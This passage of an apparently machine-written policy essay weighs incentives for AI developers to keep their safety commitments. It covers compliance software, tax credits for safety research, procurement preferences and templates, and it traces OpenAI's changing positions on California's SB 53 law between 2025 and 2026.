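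Automation would do little to reduce some of the largest costs. Besides mandatory waiting periods, the paper's examples include guarding a data centre and red-teaming that depends on human participants. A cheaper test might show sooner that a model needs stronger safeguards, but the developer would still lose sales while it built them.

The paper also suggests inspecting companies less often if they properly use approved compliance software. This would be a valuable reward, but a developer could give the software incomplete information. Under the proposal, companies that did so would not qualify for the reward, so somebody would still have to check that the information was complete. Because the triggers are only a proposal, there is no evidence yet of how they would affect adherence.

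### Tax credits and government contracts

A subsidy can lower the substantive cost of safety work. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on an American credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Arbel, a law professor, argues that drug companies already had enough money and the credit changed how they spent it. He thinks AI companies similarly have the resources for safety work but use them elsewhere, and says that OpenAI gave its safety team only 1% to 2% of its computing power after pledging 20%.

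A tax credit for safety research can be expensive for what it achieves. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $400 million on safety research, and a 20% credit leads it to spend another $50 million. The government pays 20% of the whole $450 million, or $90 million, so each extra dollar of research costs taxpayers $1.80. Limiting the credit to spending above the previous year's level would reduce the amount paid for research the developer would have done anyway.

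Companies might also relabel ordinary research as safety research. The two are hard to separate, partly because scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable. Arbel would use audits to limit this, and he doubts that a company would work hard to divert a modest subsidy into capability research it already has strong reasons to fund. But a company could claim the subsidy for work it was already doing, without diverting any money.

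Two of Arbel's other ideas could do more to help developers keep expensive promises. One is a tax credit, worth perhaps 10% of the price, for customers who use AI services with a safety certificate. The other is to give developers with strong safety records priority for federal contracts. If a developer sold $10 billion of certified services a year, a 10% credit would be worth $1 billion to its customers. Losing the certificate could then hurt the developer far more than a $1 million fine under SB 53. The government would need reliable audits to decide which services qualified.

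Arbel supports his case with an American workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. But workplaces must meet the programme's standards to join, so it may attract those that were already safe, just as cooperative tax programmes seem to attract taxpayers who already comply. His proposals for AI companies are untested.

### The case for making compliance easier

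Some failures to meet commitments benefit nobody, and inexpensive help can prevent them. Anthropic, for example, gained nothing from the ambiguous passage that led to one of its lapses in 2024. In Belgium, simpler tax letters led many late payers to pay sooner, with no change in penalties. A template that costs almost nothing and prevents a few such failures is worth having, even if it does not make expensive commitments easier to keep.

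Less paperwork could also leave developers more time for safety work. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warns that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources that developers, especially small ones, could better put into safety. This is plausible for a start-up, but a large developer's estimated paperwork costs are too small to matter much. Writing reports could still take time away from its safety tests if the same few experts have to do both.

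Standard forms can make enforcement easier too. If every developer lists its thresholds, test results and safeguards in the same order, an auditor can quickly see what is missing. Shared legal wording also gave Illinois legislators a base to which they could add a yearly audit. Simplification and auditing can therefore support each other, as long as the simpler rules still contain requirements worth checking.

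Measures that help companies comply are also easier to pass into law than mandates. Arbel argues that tax credits and procurement preferences can succeed where mandates face organised opposition, and that they don't prevent stricter rules later. This makes them a sensible first step, but we can't infer from this how much they would improve adherence.

### Formality and weak equivalence

A template can make it easier for companies to comply without doing much. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights criticises statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", because an auditor cannot check them. A template can spread this kind of wording to many companies at once. The summary of the August 2025 version of METR's template said that "independent external assessment may inform decisions". The November summary was much firmer. It had the developer give outside evaluators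 access to its most capable models for each identified risk, unless a model qualified as similar to or safer than an earlier one. Companies that copied the November wording would have made a commitment that an auditor could test, instead of promising almost nothing, as the August wording did.

States that align their laws may also settle on the weakest version. New York, for example, gave up its ban on unsafe releases when it adopted California's text, though it kept its shorter reporting deadline. Assemblymember Bores said the outcome proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". According to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026 and still in committee would require New York's new AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks. A state can therefore strengthen a shared text, but opponents can then accuse it of creating the patchwork of state laws that alignment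 was meant to prevent.

### OpenAI's two positions on SB 53

Companies can also use complaints about compliance burdens to seek weaker duties. In the post accompanying its August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This was a reasonable argument for exempting small developers, and SB 53 now exempts them from most of its requirements. But the argument did not justify OpenAI's other request, which would have made the law easier for large developers to satisfy.

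Industry groups argued that the audits in the Illinois bill were premature because there were no certified auditors or settled standards. NYU Stern replied that the audits would not begin until 2028, which left time to certify auditors and settle standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so the largest developers do not always ask for weaker rules.

By August 2026 OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53, and according to The Next Web it was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own new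 safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In September OpenAI went further, calling for mandatory national rules and supporting four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and another on approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane still wanted states to adopt common safeguards, but added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

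One objection is that heavier rules would protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August proposals could create a regulatory "moat", because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He also accepted that more capable models might need such protections. OpenAI says national safety rules should cover only a handful of well-funded companies, which would spare most start-ups. But a competitor just large enough to fall under the rules would still have to build monitoring that OpenAI already has.

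In 2025, OpenAI asked for credit for agreements it had made or planned to sign, and in 2026 it asked for the law to require precautions it had begun to take. Self-interest could explain both requests, but they would have opposite effects on whether developers keep their commitments. The 2025 proposal would have let a developer satisfy California's requirements without showing that it had done what it promised. The 2026 proposal would require every covered developer to monitor its models, so OpenAI could no longer drop the practice just because it had become too expensive.
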